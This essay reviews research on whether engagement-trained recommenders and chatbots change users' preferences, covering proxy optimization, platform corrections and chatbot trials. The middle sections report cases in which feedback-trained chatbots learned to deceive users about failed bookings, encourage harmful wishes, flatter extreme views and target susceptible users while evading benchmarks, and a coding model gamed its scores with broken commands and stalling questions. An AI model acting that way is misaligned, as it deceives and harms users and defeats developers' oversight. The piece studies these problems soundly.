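Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this problem with a simple model of a recommender. Its designer cares about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. She values the sum of the four, but users' limited attention means that the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. She puts only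 revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Suppose the feed starts out diverse and good for the community:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Value to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout. The designer gains at first, because she has plenty of diversity and little revenue, but she ends up worse off than she started, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under certain conditions, including that the neglected qualities can get bad enough, optimizing any fixed proxy that leaves something out will eventually make things worse.

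Small errors in a proxy can also have large consequences. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a proxy that gives a little credit for something useful only as a step towards the real goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points but is followed by 1,000 steps with no reward, which averages about 0.1 points a step. Staying at the stage before the goal earns 5 points a step, so the system scores higher if it never reaches the goal. A platform that rewards return visits because satisfied people tend to come back could make a similar mistake.

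The paper by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also contains the best defence of the optimist's conclusion. If the designer can replace the proxy at regular intervals, each new version can target whatever she would currently gain most from improving. In the table, she would stop pushing for revenue halfway. This guarantees improvement until no further trade-off would leave her better off, provided that the system doesn't waste resources, changes things slowly compared with how often she updates the proxy, and doesn't interfere with her ability to update it.

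The model also assumes that she can see all four quantities and that her preferences stay fixed. A company can't observe a community's well-being as easily as someone watching the boat can see that it is going in circles. The company could ask people, but Shah suggested that a model trained on thousands of people's considered judgements might still give high scores to dangerous posts unlike any in its training examples, such as posts encouraging suicide.

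### Who corrected the feeds

Platforms have changed course several times, so we can look at who noticed the problem and whether their judgement depended on the feed.

| Change | How the problem came to light | Independence from the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Google made its ad auction count long-run effects (2011) | Staff compared groups of users after giving them the same ads | High for clicks, but the test didn't measure what people wanted |
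| YouTube moved from clicks to watch time (2012) | Clicks had rewarded misleading thumbnails | Partial, since viewers could compare a video with its thumbnail |
| YouTube promoted fewer borderline videos (from 2019) | Journalists had criticized its recommendations the year before | Fairly high, though journalists use YouTube too |
| Facebook used predicted survey answers to rank political posts (2020) | Users said which posts were worth their time | Low, since most had presumably used the feed for years |

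Outsiders can't be sure what prompted each decision, and regulators don't feature in these accounts, but the correction didn't come from engagement data alone. Staff had to run unusual experiments, and people had to compare the results with standards they hadn't learned from the feed. The correction did happen, which partly supports the optimist. But it also suggests that a recommender's everyday feedback isn't enough to correct it, and that people outside that loop matter a great deal.

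Surveys are probably the least independent of these routes. If a feed had changed what someone wants, her answers would reflect her new wants. A commenter on Vendrov and Nixon's post who worked on Netflix's recommender described another difficulty. People say they prefer uplifting documentaries but watch reality crime shows. If following their stated preferences made more of them cancel, it would be unclear what Netflix should conclude. The commenter thought that subscriptions should keep the company roughly aligned with its customers, since they pay for what they want. A subscription is a better test of what someone wants than a click, but she might also keep paying out of habit.

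Shlegeris (2022), in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, argues that if AI advances gradually, many alignment problems will appear in weaker systems first and industry will work on them. Clickbait fits this pattern well, but a durable change in preferences might not, because the people it affects would be satisfied with their feeds and have no reason to complain. Companies may also fail to fix problems they know about. Sentinel, a forecasting group, lists among the obstacles to better recommenders a "multipolar trap", in which a company that gives up engagement for its users' sake may lose out to rivals that don't.

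According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored training its recommender to optimize over a longer period, partly to avoid clickbait, but doing so can bring back the incentive to change what users want.

Vendrov and Nixon also worried that success with recommenders could lead the public to trust AI systems with more decisions, even if the methods behind that success stopped working for more capable systems. They guessed that solving the problem for recommenders would solve 1% to 10% of the problem for AI in general, but could imagine the true figure being 0.1% or 90%.

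## Whether the record on feeds predicts anything about conversational AI

Enormous numbers of people also use assistants such as ChatGPT and companion chatbots such as those on Character.AI, and some developers train them on users' reactions. Experiments on feeds found small average effects on political attitudes and some signs of lasting habits, but they provided very little evidence about tastes. How well these findings apply to chatbots depends on whether chatbots share the features that kept the effects of feeds small.

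### How an assistant differs from a feed

| Feature | Feed | Assistant | Likely effect on users, compared with a feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Picks from existing posts | Writes new text for one person | Larger |
| Exposure | One-way, on subjects the user may not have asked about | Dialogue, usually on a subject the user chose | Larger per conversation, but on fewer subjects |
| Feedback | Mostly clicks and time spent | Often ratings of whole answers | Smaller if people rate carefully, larger if they reward flattery |
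| Horizon | Usually the next response | A whole answer or conversation | Larger |
| Trust | Depends on who posted | Users often ask for advice | Larger, mainly on beliefs |
| Correction | Staff mostly see totals and averages | Staff can test answers before release | Smaller for obvious faults, unclear for rare ones |

For Russell's argument, the most important factor is how soon a system is rewarded for influencing someone. A feed that changes what someone wants is rewarded only through her later clicks, and zdgroff doubted that such a small, delayed gain would affect training. A chatbot can influence someone and be rewarded for it in the same conversation. If it fails to book a flight but convinces the user that it succeeded, she may give it a thumbs-up within seconds. Even training that counted only immediate rewards would favour that answer. However, the answer gives her a temporary false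 belief and doesn't change what she wants.

However, most people use assistants for practical tasks, such as getting help with a spreadsheet, which give the assistant few openings to change their politics. Research on 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, cited in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found that only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection.

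Ratings could be a better proxy for what users want than clicks, because a person has to judge the answer. A common worry is that people reward agreement, which teaches chatbots to be sycophantic. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this preference in three datasets of people's choices between answers. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, by 8.6 and 10.6 percentage points in two datasets but only 1.5 points in the third. Ties were the most common result in all three.

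The margin depended heavily on who was choosing. When a user had made an invalid moral claim, the margin was 23.4 points in a dataset of votes by real users, but −2.3 points in one where annotators from five countries compared answers. The datasets differ in other ways too, but this gap is a reason to expect that training on users' own ratings produces more flattery than training on outsiders' ratings.

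Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that placing a profile of the user just before the user's question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. Like the accounts people followed on X, a stored profile can keep changing what someone sees even if the person hasn't changed.

### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Language models simulated the users, since running the experiment on real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical. The simulated users rated their conversations with the chatbot, and training made well-rated answers more likely. The researchers repeated this process until the ratings stopped rising.

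| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the error | Claim the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something risky, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
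| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The chatbot began as a safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 3 that behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Rewards covered only one or two turns of conversation. Training over up to ten turns was unstable and didn't noticeably increase the harm.

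In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of users who rewarded harmful answers. Even when that share was only 2%, the chatbot learned to recognize these users from their backgrounds and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A simple calculation shows how targeting susceptible users can raise ratings. Suppose encouragement raises the chance of a thumbs-up from 30% to 80% among the susceptible 2% of users, but lowers it from 80% to 20% among everyone else. Encouraging everyone would cut the overall rate from 79% to about 21%. Encouraging only the 2% would raise it to 80%, a modest improvement that a company would probably welcome.

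Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. But in the booking setting, it led the chatbot to switch from lying to discouraging people from booking, which is harder to spot.

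The researchers designed the simulated users, so these results can't show how many real people reward harmful answers. They also provide little evidence about durable preference change. Encouraging a wish that someone already has is a harmful way to capture attention, but it doesn't create a new wish. The advice setting did reward the chatbot for changing users' behavior, but only because the simulation made the risky choice turn out well, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic.

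### Training on real users

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues ran an experiment on Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. They trained a small model to predict whether a user would keep talking after a reply and whether she would press a button to get a different one. For each turn, the chatbot wrote four possible replies and sent the one the model rated best. Over 30 days, they compared groups of new users whose chatbots used different versions of this model with a group whose chatbots used none.

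| What the model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations the most did the least to bring people back. This resembles YouTube's experience with ranking by clicks alone, and suggests that conversation length is a poor proxy for whether people will return. The predictions covered only the next message or two, yet using them affected behaviour a month later. There was no washout period, so this doesn't show that what anyone wanted had changed.

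Meta has since trained chatbots on similar signals. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model that predicts whether a reply will get a "love" reaction. Training a chatbot to earn these reactions, as well as to be helpful and safe, increased them by 28% in live tests.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how Meta refined its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 generations, using real users' conversations and models that estimate engagement. Seven of eight newly deployed versions increased engagement in week-long tests, by up to 19.4% on one measure. The chatbots also became much better at following instructions, so people may have talked to them more because they were more useful. A week is too short to tell whether users would tire of the new versions, let alone whether the chatbots had changed what users want.

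Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, trains its Composer model on how users respond to the model's work. The signals include whether a programmer keeps an edit and whether she sends a dissatisfied follow-up, according to Daily Dose of Data Science, which dates Cursor's account to March 2026. In Cursor's test, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

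According to daily.dev's summary, Cursor's model also learned to issue broken commands to avoid bad scores, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Cursor can release a new version every five hours, so it can correct such faults quickly, though it could also spread new ones quickly. Cursor can also check whether code runs, while a chatbot developer has no comparable way to check whether a conversation about loneliness went well.

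These accounts show that some developers train on engagement and implied satisfaction, but they concern social chatbots and a coding tool, so they don't show how much the largest general-purpose assistants rely on such signals. OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimizing language models for well-being, cites OpenAI's rollbacks as evidence that optimizing for short-term approval can work against users' long-term interests.

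### Whether people come to want the chatbot

Using a chatbot might also change how much people want one. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and seemingly eager for a relationship, and randomly assigned people to them.

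The study distinguishes liking an experience from wanting to continue it. In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. But averaged over the month, people with the warmer versions were 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended. At the end, they also rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5). Their mental health and social lives were no better than those of people with the colder versions.

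This is better evidence of a new want than anything in the experiments on feeds, because Kirk and colleagues asked people directly about their future intentions and adjusted for what they had said before the trial. It has three main weaknesses:

- People answered on the last day of the trial, before any washout period. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered after a month without AI conversations. The version they had used made no detectable difference to their intentions, but one session is a much smaller dose.
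- The trial compared warm chatbots with cold ones. Some of the difference may come from people whom a cold chatbot had put off the idea.
- Beliefs could explain part of the effect. Four weeks with the warmer versions also raised people's belief that AI is actually conscious by 4.9 points, and someone who believes this might seek its company for that reason.

Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they call a sign of dependency. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because about 68% of people showed rising "wanting" and 41% showed falling "liking", so 28% would show both if the two trends were unrelated (0.68 × 0.41). The comparison between versions of the chatbot is more informative, with the warmer ones producing about one extra case for every 23 people.

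In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial with 981 people, who had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who used it for longer each day ended up more emotionally dependent on it, but they chose how long to talk, so dependence may have led to longer use.

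After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found slightly less dependence with the voices than with text. The adjustment makes this hard to interpret, because the expressive voice seems to have made people talk longer (6.2 minutes a day, versus 4.4 for text). Personal conversations also led to slightly less dependence than open-ended ones. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one made people more dependent overall.

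Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of taking assistants away by randomly assigning 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Two weeks after the restriction ended, people in the 14-day group reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on AI than the one-day group. Similarly, people who left Facebook and Instagram for several weeks used them less afterward.

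But the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records showed no significant difference in use. The data on time spent are too noisy to contradict the survey, since the published figures imply an interval of roughly −1.0 to 0.8 SD. The counts of chat sessions are more precise and rule out a fall of more than about 0.2 SD. People may have cut back on other assistants or overestimated how much they had changed.

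Giving up AI also made people less lonely, by 0.10 SD during the two weeks and 0.16 SD at the follow-up. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help instead. The follow-up figure is less reliable because 76% of the 14-day group answered that survey, compared with 66% of the other group.

The longer-term evidence is observational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of those, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether. Attachment therefore doesn't keep everyone using chatbots, though the people who didn't reply may differ from those who did. Studying the people who stopped could help show what remains after use ends, but without random assignment, researchers couldn't separate the chatbot's effect from people's reasons for quitting.

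### Language models inside recommenders

The line between feeds and assistants is also becoming less clear. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) used language models to reorder YouTube's recommendations to suit the last ten videos a viewer had watched. The study drew on the viewing histories of 97 Americans and focused on right-leaning sessions.

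In YouTube's own order, a video from the viewer's side of politics had a 50% chance of ranking above one that wasn't. The language models raised this to between 59% and 71%. Two of the three models also raised the chance of a conspiratorial or extreme video outranking other videos from 48% to a little over 60%. The third, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had no detectable effect on these videos.

The instruction to match people's histories seems to be the main cause, since a simpler method that matched videos by the similarity of their text had effects at least as large on most of these measures. When Ghasemian and colleagues told the models to broaden the range of views and move problematic videos down, the 48% fell to between 24% and 43%. The new rankings still matched viewers' interests at least as well as YouTube's order did. A developer can therefore change such a recommender's priorities with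 a few sentences, for better or worse. No viewers saw these rankings, so this is evidence only about exposure.

*RLHF Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Alignment with Implicit User Feedback* (2025) proposes a recommender that converses with its users, which would combine the two kinds of system more fully. Training would reward it for satisfying users, as estimated partly from their engagement. Such a system would have a feed's incentive to hold attention and an assistant's ability to argue for its suggestions.

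### What carries over, and what would tell

Usage records, short tests and averages have the same limits in studies of chatbots as in studies of feeds, and saved data poses the same problem. Habit seems the most likely lasting effect of both, although the evidence from ChatGPT users is mixed.

The small political effects found in feed experiments give less reason for optimism about chatbots than about feeds, particularly on beliefs. The experiments rearranged or removed other people's posts, so their results don't limit how much a system could influence people by writing to them individually. The argument that changing users brings a recommender too little reward, too late, also doesn't apply to a chatbot that can earn a good rating in the same conversation. These differences don't show that chatbots durably change what people want.

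The cheapest useful test would repeat the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues and question everyone again after a month without the chatbot. If half of the 5.8-point effect remained, a trial of the same size would have only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80% would take about two-thirds more people.

To test whether training on users' ratings durably changes what people want, a developer could randomly assign people a chatbot trained on those ratings or one trained on outside experts' ratings for several months. Everyone would then use the same chatbot, with no memory of earlier conversations, during a washout period. If the groups still chose differently after receiving the same information, the training would have had a durable effect. No experiment has yet shown such an effect for a feed. The developer would also need to report results separately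 for people who seemed susceptible at the start.
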